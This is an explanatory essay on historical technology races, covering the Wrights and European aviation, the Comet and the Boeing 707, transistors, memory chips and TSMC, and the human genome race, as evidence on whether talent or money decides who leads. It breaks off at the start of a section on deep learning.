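Two other expensive projects failed along with Langley's. Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and the French government paid for a machine by Clément Ader that did not succeed. Gliding was the better approach, but most of the people who tried it also failed, and two of them, Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, died in crashes.

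### How the lead moved to Europe

The Wrights had a practical airplane by the end of 1905. They did not fly from 1906 to 1908 while they waited for a patent and looked for buyers. Their public flights in 1908 made them famous, and the next year wealthy investors formed the Wright Company and paid them $100,000 in cash, plus stock and royalties. Their patent was so broad that almost any successful airplane infringed it, and they demanded payment from anyone who built airplanes for sale or charged people to watch them fly.

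Their main American rival was Glenn Curtiss, a former motorcycle racer. The Wright Company sued his firm in August 1909 and won an injunction in January 1910 that lasted only a few months, according to ABA Journal's *Wright Brothers Awarded Patent on Flying Machine*. An appeals court ruled for the Wrights in January 1914. Later that year the Smithsonian paid Curtiss $2,000 to rebuild and test Langley's machine. A successful flight would restore Langley's reputation and make the Wrights' patent look weaker. The machine flew 150 feet, but Curtiss had changed the wings, the bracing and the controls.

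Historians disagree about how much harm the Wrights' patent lawsuits did. The National Park Service's *Dayton, Aviation, and the First World War* blames America's slow progress on the lawsuits and a small market. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that government officials invented the story that patents blocked manufacturers. Oxford University Press's *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014) adds that the Wrights licensed their patent widely and did not stop Curtiss from manufacturing after they won. Curtiss's company became the largest American airplane maker before the war, so the suits did not shut down production, though they took up years of the Wrights' time.

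The historian Tom Crouch blames low US spending instead, in a passage in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015). Between 1908 and 1913, the United States spent $435,000 on aviation. Germany spent $28 million, and all countries other than the United States spent about $94 million in total. European governments bought aircraft and paid for research laboratories, while large prizes encouraged better engines and airframes. The government orders helped manufacturers build complementary assets, such as factories, that a patent alone could not provide.

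France led in aviation by 1914. Its military had 260 airplanes, compared with Britain's 29 and America's 6. The RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1913* lists French records for speed, at 126 miles per hour, and distance, at 1,021 kilometers. Spending does not fully explain France's lead, since Germany had spent more, although much of Germany's money went into airships.

After entering the First World War in April 1917, the United States tried to catch up by setting aside $640 million for military aviation, nearly seven times what all other countries had spent between 1908 and 1913. When the war ended 18 months later, American pilots were still flying European fighters. The Army had ordered thousands of copies of British and French fighters from Curtiss, but none reached Europe. The British design needed extensive changes to fit a heavier American engine, and the Army canceled its order for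 the French one, then ordered a British version. Even with so much money, 18 months was not long enough to develop experienced manufacturers and settle on what they should build.

### The Comet and the Boeing 707

By the end of the Second World War, American companies dominated the market for propeller airliners. A British government committee hoped to overtake them with a jet, and the government ordered the prototypes of de Havilland's Comet, so the company had state money behind it. The Comet first flew in July 1949, two weeks before a Canadian rival that never went into production, and began carrying paying passengers in May 1952.

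On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets, made dozens of modifications and resumed service in March, although investigators had not found the cause. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the fleet stopped flying again.

Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. The fuselage burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those it had already made in service. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads eventually crack a part that could easily bear the same load once. In the Comet, cracks began near the corners of openings such as windows, where stress was highest.

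Before the accidents, De Havilland's engineers tested a section of fuselage for fatigue by putting it through more than 15,000 cycles of pressure. But they had already used the same section for a test at much higher pressure, which made the metal around its openings more resistant to fatigue than in the aircraft that carried passengers. The engineers were skilled, but nobody yet understood the problem well, and the test gave them false confidence.

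In 1952, Boeing decided to spend about $16 million of its own money on a jet prototype, which first flew in July 1954. Its engineers had learned about swept wings and engines hung below them from designing the B-47 bomber for the Air Force. Within months of the first flight, the Air Force ordered tankers based on the prototype and eventually bought more than 700. Lockheed had won the official competition to design a tanker, but Boeing could deliver sooner because its prototype was already flying. The military orders gave Boeing a production line and experience that helped it build its airliner, the 707.

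Boeing gained time and knowledge from the Comet's accidents. It gave the 707 a strong fuselage with metal straps to stop cracks from spreading. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled American manufacturers admitting that one of them would have had similar accidents if the Comet had not had them first. But Boeing had settled the basic design of its prototype before the accidents, so they do not explain the 707's size and speed.

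De Havilland was first again when its improved Comet began transatlantic jet service on October 4, 1958, three weeks before the 707 entered service on the same route. But the 707 was faster and carried about twice as many passengers. Without the accidents, the Comet would have sold for several more years, but it would probably still have lost the market once the larger aircraft arrived.

Boeing's closest competitor, the American company Douglas, had excellent engineers and better relationships with airlines. It also had profitable propeller airliners to protect, like the incumbent in Reinganum's model, and it committed to a jet three years after Boeing. In 1955 the airline Pan Am ordered 25 of Douglas's planned DC-8s and only 20 of Boeing's 707s, and Boeing widened the 707's cabin to compete. Boeing went on to build more than 800 of the jets, compared with 556 DC-8s and 114 Comets. Because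 Douglas also had talented engineers, Boeing's early prototype and military orders are the likelier reasons for the difference.

### Who won at each finish line

| Finish line | Powered flight | Jet airliners |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | The Wrights in 1903, mainly through skill | De Havilland in 1949, through skill and state support |
| Commercial lead | French manufacturers by 1914, with strong state support | Boeing by about 1960, through skill, military orders and lessons from the Comet |
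| Lasting lead | American airliner manufacturers by the late 1930s, but not the Wrights' company | Boeing, until Airbus overtook it in the 2000s |

Talented people with very little money won only the first demonstration of powered flight, which cost the Wrights less than $1,000. By 1952 a prototype airliner cost $16 million, which even the most gifted engineers could not fund from a bicycle shop's profits, as the Wrights had funded their work. The companies that could afford to compete all employed able engineers. Forecasters should therefore find out what a decisive experiment costs in another race before judging how much a small, brilliant team can achieve there.

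## Transistors, memory chips and leading-edge chipmaking

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, tiny devices that switch and amplify electric current. Three physicists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built the first transistor in 1947. Ten years later, eight scientists started a company with about $1.4 million of outside money, and it transformed the industry. A leading-edge chip factory now costs more than $10 billion. The race to make better chips therefore shows how talented newcomers fare as the cost of competing rises.

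### Why AT&T shared the transistor

AT&T's Bell Labs had both talent and money. The transistor's inventors, John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley, won the Nobel Prize in 1956. AT&T's group of companies employed about 750,000 people, and its revenue in 1950 equaled 1.9% of American GDP, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). Yet AT&T never dominated transistor sales, because it chose to share the technology and the law kept it from selling chips on the open market.

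The US government had sued in 1949 to break up AT&T, and the company's managers did not want to draw attention to its power by charging high prices for licenses. Its engineers had another reason for sharing. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, quote an AT&T vice president who thought the company "couldn't make all the technical contributions" itself. AT&T's telephone network was also a valuable complementary asset, so the company would gain from better transistors whoever invented them.

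In 1952 AT&T began licensing its transistor patents to other companies for $25,000, which counted toward later royalties. More than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to make them. Sony, then a struggling young firm, bought a license in 1953 and later sold more than 1.5 million pocket radios. After Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs, he perfected the silicon transistor for his new employer.

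Nagler and colleagues matched 72 of the transistor patents with other companies' patents of the same age, field and earlier citation count. After 1952, other companies' citations of the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the average for the comparison group. The match is imperfect because few inventions resemble the transistor, but a test that did not rely on matching gave similar results. Young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. Firms that had attended the courses responded most strongly relative to their usual patenting. Most of the additional citations still came from firms that had not attended, so inventors could evidently learn a lot without meeting Bell's engineers.

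### The eight who left Shockley

Shockley left Bell Labs in 1955 and started Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in California under the businessman Arnold Beckman's company. He hired an outstanding group of young scientists, including Robert Noyce, Gordon Moore and Jean Hoerni. Noyce and Moore wanted to make silicon transistors by diffusion, heating silicon so that impurities spread into it and form the transistor's layers. All About Circuits recounts that Shockley was not interested because he hoped to invent a device that would improve on the transistor as much as the transistor had improved on the vacuum tube. The staff complained to Beckman, who promised to hire a manager to stand between them and Shockley, but Shockley would not give up control of daily decisions.

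In the fall of 1957, eight of the scientists left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor with money from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast company. Hoerni soon invented the planar process, which formed the transistor inside a flat piece of silicon, under a layer of oxide that stayed in place to protect it. Earlier silicon transistors had exposed edges that dirt could easily spoil. Workers could also make many planar transistors at once on the same slice. Noyce then extended the method to the integrated circuit, several connected transistors on one piece of silicon.

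By the end of 1961, Fairchild was the largest American producer of high-performance silicon transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. The average price of a silicon transistor fell from $17.81 in 1957 to $0.86 in 1965. Shockley's laboratory never became a commercial success.

This is unusually good evidence about management, because the same eight people worked for both companies. Unlike Langley, who had a great reputation but poor judgment about the central technical problem, Shockley understood transistors as well as anyone alive. He was also good at spotting talent. He lost because he chose the wrong project and would not listen to the people he had hired. Fairchild was also lucky, because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik within weeks of the company's founding and the space race increased demand for silicon transistors.

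### The government as a customer

American military and space agencies bought between 36% and 39% of the semiconductor industry's output from 1955 to 1958, and 48% in 1960. They bought all the integrated circuits that American companies sold in 1962 and 55% of those sold in 1965. These orders paid for the manufacturing experience that brought costs down. By 1978 the government's share had fallen to 10%, because computer makers and other industries had become much bigger customers.

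The government was a better judge of products than of research proposals. In 1959, AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight established makers of vacuum tubes received 78% of the government's semiconductor research money but made only 37% of the industry's sales. When the military bought devices, it cared mainly about who could deliver them, and newer firms made 69% of sales to the military. Langlois and Steinmueller point out that the military's own programs to miniaturize circuits all failed, while Fairchild and Texas Instruments developed the integrated circuit without government support. One of these programs occupied about 50 professionals at Westinghouse, which may have contributed to the company's decline in semiconductors.

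The established firms had large laboratories and plenty of money, but by 1975 only RCA remained among the ten leading American sellers of integrated circuits. One explanation is that semiconductors were a small part of their business and got little attention from top managers, while Fairchild and Texas Instruments made them their top priority.

### Japan's rise in memory chips

Noyce and Moore left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, which developed the dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the type of chip that holds the data a computer is working on. Intel had more than 80% of the DRAM market at its height in the 1970s, according to Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, but only 2% to 3% by 1984. Most of its American rivals lost ground too. Langlois and Steinmueller give the largest share that each country's companies reached in successive generations of DRAM, leaving out the chips that IBM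 and AT&T made for themselves:

| Capacity of chip | Japanese companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1K (about 1,000 bits) | 5% | 95% |
| 4K | 17% | 83% |
| 16K | 41% | 59% |
| 64K | 71% | 29% |
| 256K | 92% | 8% |
| 1M (about 1 million bits) | 96% | 4% |
| 4M | 98% | 2% |

Many Americans credited Japan's success in memory chips to the VLSI Project, a joint research program that Japan's government organized from 1976 to 1980. It cost about $330 million, and the government paid 40%. The five participating companies opposed a shared laboratory and accepted it only to get the subsidies. Research in their own laboratories took 80% to 85% of the budget. Much of the project's work was on drawing circuits with electron beams, a method that did not replace the existing optical one. Matsushita, which was not in the project, announced a chip that met the project's goals before the project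 did.

Shin still thinks the project helped by giving the companies a common direction (*Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, 2015). They had copied each new American chip, only to find that the Americans had moved on to the next one. During the project, they developed two generations of chips at once and put most of their effort into manufacturing methods.

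Japanese chipmakers also invested a larger share of their sales in factories and equipment, 17.8% from 1973 to 1978, compared with 12% for American chipmakers. The Japanese companies sold many other electronic products, and the profits from these let them keep investing in chips through recessions. American companies that specialized in chips lacked this income, so they cut investment in bad years and ran short of capacity when demand recovered.

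Money alone would not have produced better chips, though. Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips in 1980 and found that those from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one. For the 64K generation, Japanese engineers chose a conservative design they could make with familiar methods. Several American companies tried radical new designs and ran into production problems.

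### What Intel's inventors had neglected

*Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) explains that the Japanese companies succeeded more because of their manufacturing than because of subsidies, cheap capital and a protected home market, which Intel's executives at first thought were the causes. In the 1970s, usually only 10% to 20% of the chips Intel made worked. This percentage, called the yield, has a large effect on cost. If it costs $1,000 to process a slice of silicon with 200 chips on it, each working chip costs $25 at a yield of 20% and about $6 at a yield of 80%.

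Low yields did Intel little harm while nobody else could make its products. It would invent a chip, charge a high price and move on to a new product when competitors copied it. Intel's engineers began visiting Japanese plants in late 1983, looking for somewhere to make the company's older products, and found yields of around 90%. Intel had raised its own average yield to 50% by mid-1984, but its factories were still much less productive than the Japanese plants.

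In November 1984, Intel decided not to manufacture the 1M DRAM it had just designed, and about a year later it announced that it would leave the DRAM market. DRAMs were only 5% of its sales by then. Japanese companies posed a greater danger to Intel when they cut the price of another kind of memory chip, Intel's most profitable product, by 90% in nine months. Intel lost about $200 million in 1986.

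Craig Barrett, a former professor of materials science, took over Intel's manufacturing in 1985. He closed eight factories, cut nearly 5,000 jobs and adopted Japanese methods. His engineers also standardized the remaining factories, so that a process that worked in one would work in the others. By the early 1990s, Intel was as efficient as its main Japanese competitors, and in 1992 it became the world's largest chipmaker. Intel also grew because the personal computer boom created huge demand for its microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, and because it stopped licensing rivals to make its newest one.

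Intel had some of the best inventors in the industry throughout this crisis, but it lacked skill at running factories, a talent that rarely brings fame. A forecaster who judged chip companies by their inventions in 1980 would have picked the wrong winner in memory.

### Samsung's large bet

Samsung began investing heavily in memory chips in the early 1980s, against the advice of a Korean public research institute. The institute told the government that a country could support a chip industry only if it had more than 100 million people, an average income above $10,000 and strong domestic demand. Korea met none of these conditions. Samsung sold its first DRAM in 1984, years behind the leaders.

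From 1987 to 1992, Samsung's semiconductor division spent an average of 39.8% of its revenue on factories and equipment, almost twice the industry average of 20.5%. Its annual investment in DRAMs from 1988 to 1991 was 2.3 times Toshiba's. The Samsung group was not much richer than its competitors, with sales of $21.1 billion in 1987, compared with $20.2 billion for Toshiba and $23.6 billion for Hitachi. But a single family controlled Samsung and could keep putting money into one business for years, while the Japanese leaders were moving investment into other kinds of chips that seemed more profitable.

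Samsung also used its money well. It was among the first to make chips on eight-inch silicon wafers instead of six-inch ones. The larger wafers were 1.8 times as productive, but the equipment cost Samsung only 1.2 times as much because it bought during a recession, when suppliers gave discounts. Each dollar therefore bought about 50% more output. Samsung's engineers chose to build memory cells upward from the chip's surface, while Toshiba and NEC dug trenches for theirs and later had to switch methods.

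Toshiba made a sample 16M DRAM slightly before Samsung in 1989, and Toshiba's chip was much faster. But Samsung was the first to mass-produce the chip, in 1991, partly because its design and production engineers worked together on the same site. Samsung became the largest maker of DRAMs in 1992 and of all memory chips in 1993.

Japanese companies might have resisted longer if they could have kept spending. VLSI Research (2012) notes that the bonds they had sold to pay for their expansion came due in the early 1990s, just as Japan's banks fell into crisis and a stronger yen made exports less profitable. Samsung also benefited from a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan, which put a floor under DRAM prices and gave Korean companies time to recover their early investments.

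### How Intel fell behind TSMC

Intel kept its lead in manufacturing processors until the late 2010s, when it was overtaken by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. The nanometer figures in the names of chip generations are now marketing labels, and Intel's 10-nanometer generation was roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometer one. Intel planned to introduce its version around 2016 but did not ship it in volume until 2019. TSMC was mass-producing its version in 2018.

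Intel lost to TSMC despite outspending it. Intel spent about $13.5 billion on research and development in 2018, more than four times as much as TSMC. Much of that went into designing processors, which TSMC doesn't do, but Intel also spent more than TSMC on factories and equipment that year.

Intel could buy the same chipmaking machines as TSMC. The most advanced chips now depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it. In 2012 Intel agreed to put about $4.1 billion into ASML's shares and research, around three times TSMC's contribution. Yet TSMC was using EUV in mass production by 2019, while Intel did not sell its first processors made with EUV until late 2023.

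TSMC's first 7-nanometer chips used the older kind of light, as Intel's 10-nanometer chips did, so EUV does not explain how TSMC got ahead. Intel had tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single step, and its yields were poor for years. Its managers later admitted that they had been too ambitious. TSMC took smaller steps, much as Japanese companies had done with the 64K DRAM. It also made huge numbers of smartphone chips for Apple and others, which gave its engineers more production to learn from. The most likely explanation for Intel's fall is a bad technical plan that its managers were slow to correct, combined with TSMC's greater volume.

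TSMC was still ahead at the start of 2026. It had begun mass-producing 2-nanometer chips in late 2025, was earning about 70% of global contract chipmaking revenue, and made most of the advanced processors that AI companies use. Intel had also started producing a competing generation of chips but had few outside customers.

### How much know-how one engineer can carry

Liang Mong-song helped develop several generations of TSMC's technology before leaving in 2009. He joined Samsung in 2011, and TSMC sued him to protect its trade secrets. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year. By then, Samsung had started mass-producing its 14-nanometer chips, several months before TSMC had its equivalent ready, and had won part of Apple's business.

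In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was struggling with its 28-nanometer generation. Two years later SMIC was producing 14-nanometer chips. In 2022 analysts who took apart a Chinese chip concluded that SMIC had made it with 7-nanometer technology.

Two companies made unusually fast progress after hiring the same person, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Shin describes a similar case in memory chips, in which a senior Samsung engineer moved to Hynix, another Korean company, in 2001 and set up Samsung's production system there. This was crucial to Hynix's recovery a few years later. In early 2025 the company, now SK Hynix, passed Samsung in DRAM revenue.

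But much of TSMC's know-how must have stayed with the thousands of engineers who remained after Liang left, because the company won back all of Apple's main processor orders in 2016 and later pulled well ahead of Samsung. Samsung and SMIC also had large budgets and capable staff, and other TSMC engineers joined them, so it is impossible to say how much Liang contributed.

An expert can save a company from repeating a rival's mistakes, but SMIC's progress also shows that expertise cannot fully replace the right machines. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to SMIC, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and lowers yields. At the end of 2025, SMIC was still years behind TSMC.

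### Why small teams find it harder as a field matures

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They use a simple definition:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

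Doubling every two years means growth of about 35% a year. If that rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, their productivity falls by a factor of 18. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, puts the decline at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry needs twice as many researchers every ten years to maintain the same growth rate.

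If 20 people could achieve a certain percentage improvement in the early 1970s, the same improvement would now take about 360. A group like Fairchild's founders, however gifted, could not keep improving a whole chip technology today. It would also need access to a factory that costs thousands of times what Fairchild's founders raised.

The estimate is limited evidence about the value of talent. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so an expensive machine counts as extra researchers. They also measure the average across the industry, not what an exceptional team adds. The figure of 18 applies to an established line of progress. A small team may do much better with a new kind of device or a new way of designing chips, where easy ideas remain and the team can pay someone else to do the manufacturing.

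## The race to sequence the human genome

The human genome is a string of about three billion chemical units, which biologists write with the letters A, C, G and T. Sequencing the genome means working out their order. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year effort by laboratories in several countries, with a budget of about $3 billion. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, soon named Celera Genomics, to sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of that budget.

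Unlike the Wrights, Celera was a well-funded challenger. Its money came from Perkin-Elmer, which owned the company that made the sequencing machines in almost every genome laboratory. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) recalls that Celera was to have 230 machines of a new model, several times faster than the old one. At $300,000 each, they were worth about $69 million. Celera also had a large computer and, like many biotechnology companies, a star scientist, Venter. He and his colleagues had completed the first genome sequence of a free-living organism, a bacterium, in 1995.

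John Sulston headed the Sanger Centre, the project's main British laboratory, and thought comparisons of the two budgets were unfair. The $3 billion also paid for sequencing other species, developing technology and studying the ethics of genetics. The public project also aimed for a finished sequence that was 99.99% accurate by 2005, while Celera planned to stop in 2001 without closing all the gaps.

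### How to assemble a genome from fragments

The machines of the time could read only about 500 letters at once, so laboratories used shotgun sequencing. They broke many copies of the DNA at random points, read the fragments and had a computer join those that overlapped. For example, the fragments ATGCCGT, CCGTAAG and TAAGTC join to give ATGCCGTAAGTC, because the first two share CCGT and the last two share TAAG.

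Repeated passages defeat this method. In the two sequences below, GATTACA appears three times, and the hyphens are there only to make it easy to see:

TT-GATTACA-CC-GATTACA-AA-GATTACA-GG

TT-GATTACA-AA-GATTACA-CC-GATTACA-GG

If no fragment is longer than eight letters, both sequences produce the same fragments, so no computer could determine from them whether CC or AA comes first. Repeats make up about 2% of a typical bacterium's DNA but about half of a human's.

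The public project dealt with repeats by mapping the genome first. Its scientists cut the genome into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 letters, worked out where each piece belonged, and then used shotgun sequencing on one piece at a time. Most copies of any repeat were in other pieces, so they could not be confused with the copy in the piece being sequenced.

Celera skipped the map and broke up the whole genome at once. To deal with repeats, its scientists read both ends of fragments whose approximate length they knew. In the example, an 11-letter fragment that starts with TT and ends with CC shows that CC comes first, even if nobody reads the letters in between. Celera used fragments of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters, so its paired reads could span repeats of different sizes.

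James Weber, a geneticist, and Gene Myers, a computer scientist, publicly proposed whole-genome shotgun sequencing for the human genome in 1996. The public project turned it down because its scientists expected so many gaps and misplaced pieces that finishing the sequence would cost more in the end. Myers later joined Celera, which had the money to try the idea. Working with a public laboratory, Celera first tested the method on the fruit fly, and in 1999 it took about four months to read enough fragments to cover that genome.

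### What Celera's challenge changed

Venter suggested publicly that the government leave the human genome to Celera and sequence the mouse instead, and the American laboratories feared that Congress would agree. Two days later, in May 1998, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, doubled the Sanger Centre's funding so it could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. Sulston had prepared that request before anyone had heard of Celera, but he used the new company as an argument for it.

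That October the American agencies planned a rough draft of the genome by the end of 2001. Four months later the five largest public laboratories moved the date to the spring of 2000, although they had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. Francis Collins, who led the project, had worked out that this was just about possible. The calculation in Collins (2001), in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*, uses coverage, the number of times that laboratories read each letter on average:

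coverage = number of reads × letters per read × success rate ÷ length of genome

With 36 million reads a year, 500 letters per read and a success rate of 75%, the laboratories would cover the genome's three billion letters 4.5 times in a year. If the reads fall at random, they miss a share of the genome equal to about e^(−coverage), or 1% here, which is good enough for a draft.

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, gave three laboratories $81.6 million for ten months of work. Some laboratories had to increase their output tenfold within months, though past attempts to grow more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. The new machines worked badly at first and the project fell behind, but by January 2000 the project was sequencing 1,000 letters a second. Smaller laboratories complained that the large ones had pushed them aside.

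Collins denies that the project had been relaxed before Celera arrived, and says that most of the improvements would have happened anyway. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Sanger Centre's request partly supports him. The sudden change of schedule is harder to explain without Celera. Sulston writes that some laboratories didn't care about beating the company but still had to keep pace with those that did. In Lee and Wilde's model, a new rival likewise makes each competitor spend faster.

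Perkin-Elmer gained whichever side won, because the public laboratories needed its new machines to keep up with Celera. One American laboratory ordered 125 of them. Sulston quotes Perkin-Elmer's chief executive as saying "we set off an arms race". The company's equipment business reported sales of more than $1 billion in the year after Celera's launch.

Neither side wanted the other to declare victory alone. Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the public project, invited Collins and Venter to his house for pizza, and they worked out a truce. *HGP diplomacy*, an editorial in *Nature*, names Patrinos and Eric Lander, the head of a large public laboratory, as its main brokers. On June 26, 2000, Collins and Venter appeared at the White House with President Clinton. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome* called the result a "dead heat".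 The tie was partly a matter of definition because, as Sulston admits, both sides had stretched the meaning of "complete" so they could say they had a draft.

### The student who assembled the public draft

A few weeks before the announcement, the public project had plenty of data but no working way to assemble it. The project had asked David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to help find the genes. In Gitschier's interview *Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Haussler recalls that the sequence was in pieces too small to search for genes, and that the two official attempts to assemble it were failing. His group had neither the funding nor the responsibility to do the assembly. One of its researchers had designed an elegant program, but it could not handle so much data.

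Jim Kent, a graduate student in the group who had once run a computer animation company, offered to write a simpler program. The program had to reconcile 13 types of input, and he finished it in about four weeks, working day and night and icing his wrists. *The Meaning of the Life Script* reports Haussler's opinion that a team of five or ten programmers might have taken six months or a year. Kent first assembled the genome on June 22, 2000, three days before Celera completed its first assembly.

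Haussler was Kent's supervisor and may have been generous. Even so, this is strong evidence that one person's skill can matter inside a huge project. More sequencing machines would not have solved the problem, and there was no time to recruit and organize a large team. But Kent's talent and the project's resources were complements. He could use a simple strategy partly because other scientists had already mapped the pieces, and he needed data that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

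By early June, Collins's and Venter's teams had already agreed to a joint announcement at the White House, based on how much DNA the public laboratories had sequenced, so Jim Kent's assembly program did not decide who got there first. The program mattered more in the following months, when scientists analyzed the draft for publication.

### The dispute over Celera's assembly

Both sides published their drafts in February 2001. Celera had covered the genome 5.1 times with its own reads, about half the coverage Venter had once planned, and had added data that the public project had posted online. A year later, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, all leaders of the public project, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had neither tested its method properly nor produced an independent sequence.

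Waterston and colleagues objected mainly to how Celera had added the public data. Celera cut the public sequence into artificial reads of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by half, so the reads left no gaps. Real reads fall at random. Even when they cover each letter twice on average, they miss about 14% (e^(−2)) of the letters, and a program cannot join the pieces on either side of a gap. Waterston and colleagues therefore thought that Celera's program could simply reassemble the public project's work.

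They tested this on chromosome 22, which the public project had already finished. With evenly spaced reads that covered the chromosome twice, half of the assembled sequence was in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random reads that covered it five times on average, close to Celera's own coverage, that length was only 11,000 letters. They also noted that Celera's second assembly had used the public map to sort the reads into 3,845 regions, and that Celera based all its biological findings on that assembly.

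Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They had cut up 677,708 separate pieces of public sequence, most only a few thousand letters long, rather than an assembled genome. Celera's 27 million paired reads had showed the order of the pieces. They reran the test using all the public data and allowing for reading errors. The artificial reads now formed about 2.1 million stretches, three times as many as the original pieces, and half the sequence was in stretches of at least 6,800 letters. They conceded that neither of Celera's assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the whole-genome method.

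The rerun shows that chromosome 22 was too easy a test, since it was free of errors and contained only about 1% of the genome's repeats. But Celera had not published an assembly made from its own reads alone, so nobody could check how well Celera would have done without the public data.

Better evidence came from Celera's December 2001 assembly, which used the company's own reads, improved software and 104,000 pairs of reads from the ends of the public project's large pieces. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, by Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, compared it with the nearly finished public genome of 2003. The two matched in the order and direction of 97% of the sequence, though the public method was better at assembling nearly identical repeats. Many of the researchers who made the comparison had worked at Celera, but in 2007 *The Diploid Genome Sequence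 of an Individual Human*, by Levy, Sutton and colleagues, presented Venter's own genome, also assembled from shotgun reads.

The public project's scientists had been too pessimistic about the method, but they were right that Celera's 2001 draft depended on their data. Celera might have produced a good draft alone, though probably not by June 2000, because the later assembly relied on software that Celera's programmers were still improving after the race.

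### Who gained from the free data

Since 1996 the public laboratories had posted new sequence online within 24 hours. Celera could use all of it while keeping its own data from the public project. AI developers face a similar problem when rivals train models on their outputs. But the free data also hurt Celera, because customers had less reason to pay for sequence they could mostly get for free.

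Celera had promised to release its data every three months but dropped the plan. When it published its draft, it let academics download a million letters a week, so downloading the whole genome would have taken more than 50 years. They could download more if their institution promised not to pass the data on, while companies had to pay. Venter left in 2002, as Celera was turning to drug development.

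Drug companies gained from free data because they planned to profit from medicines, not from the sequence. In 1999 ten of them paid $3 million each, and the Wellcome Trust paid $14 million, to build a public database of genetic differences between people. The companies already owned the complementary assets, such as laboratories for testing drugs and the means to sell them, so a free genome made those assets more valuable.

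Two groups tied for the first demonstration, and both had able scientists and a lot of money. Perkin-Elmer made the most money from the race by selling machines to both sides. The public project took the lasting lead, as its sequence became the standard reference for biologists. It declared the sequence finished in 2003, but the hardest repeats remained unread until 2022, when *The complete sequence of a human genome*, by Nurk, Koren and colleagues, filled them in. Myers and Richard Durbin, who had worked for Sulston during the race, were both co-authors.

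### The contest to build cheaper machines

The next race was to replace the machines that both sides had used. In 2005, an American company, 454 Life Sciences, began selling the first of a new generation, which read hundreds of thousands of fragments at once. Solexa, founded by two Cambridge University chemists, followed in 2006. Its machine read only about 30 letters per fragment, far fewer than 454's, but it read millions of fragments at once and each letter cost much less.

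Such short reads would have been nearly useless for assembling a human genome from scratch. With the public sequence available, a computer only had to find where each read matched it. The public project had thus solved the hardest part of the problem at no charge to Solexa.

In 2007 Illumina, a small American maker of genetic tests, bought Solexa for about $600 million in stock, and the Swiss drug company Roche bought 454 for about $155 million. Illumina went on to dominate the market, even though Roche had far more money, with sales more than 100 times Illumina's. Illumina kept raising the number of fragments its machines could read, and 454 could not match its price per letter. Roche announced in 2013 that it would close 454.

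DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which uses official American figures, puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and $500 in 2022. The steepest fall began in 2008, as laboratories switched to the new machines. If the cost had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, it would still have been about $65,000 in 2022. 454 gave the first demonstration with a clever machine, but Illumina took a lasting commercial lead with Solexa's cheaper chemistry, which it had the money to buy and the engineers to improve.

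## Deep learning from AlexNet to DeepSeek

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards. Their victory persuaded most of the field to take up deep learning. Ten years later, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, and few groups could compete without backing from a rich company. Then, in January 2025, a little-known Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that rivaled the best American ones, and newspapers repeated a figure of less than $6 million for its training cost.

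### Two neural networks of 2012

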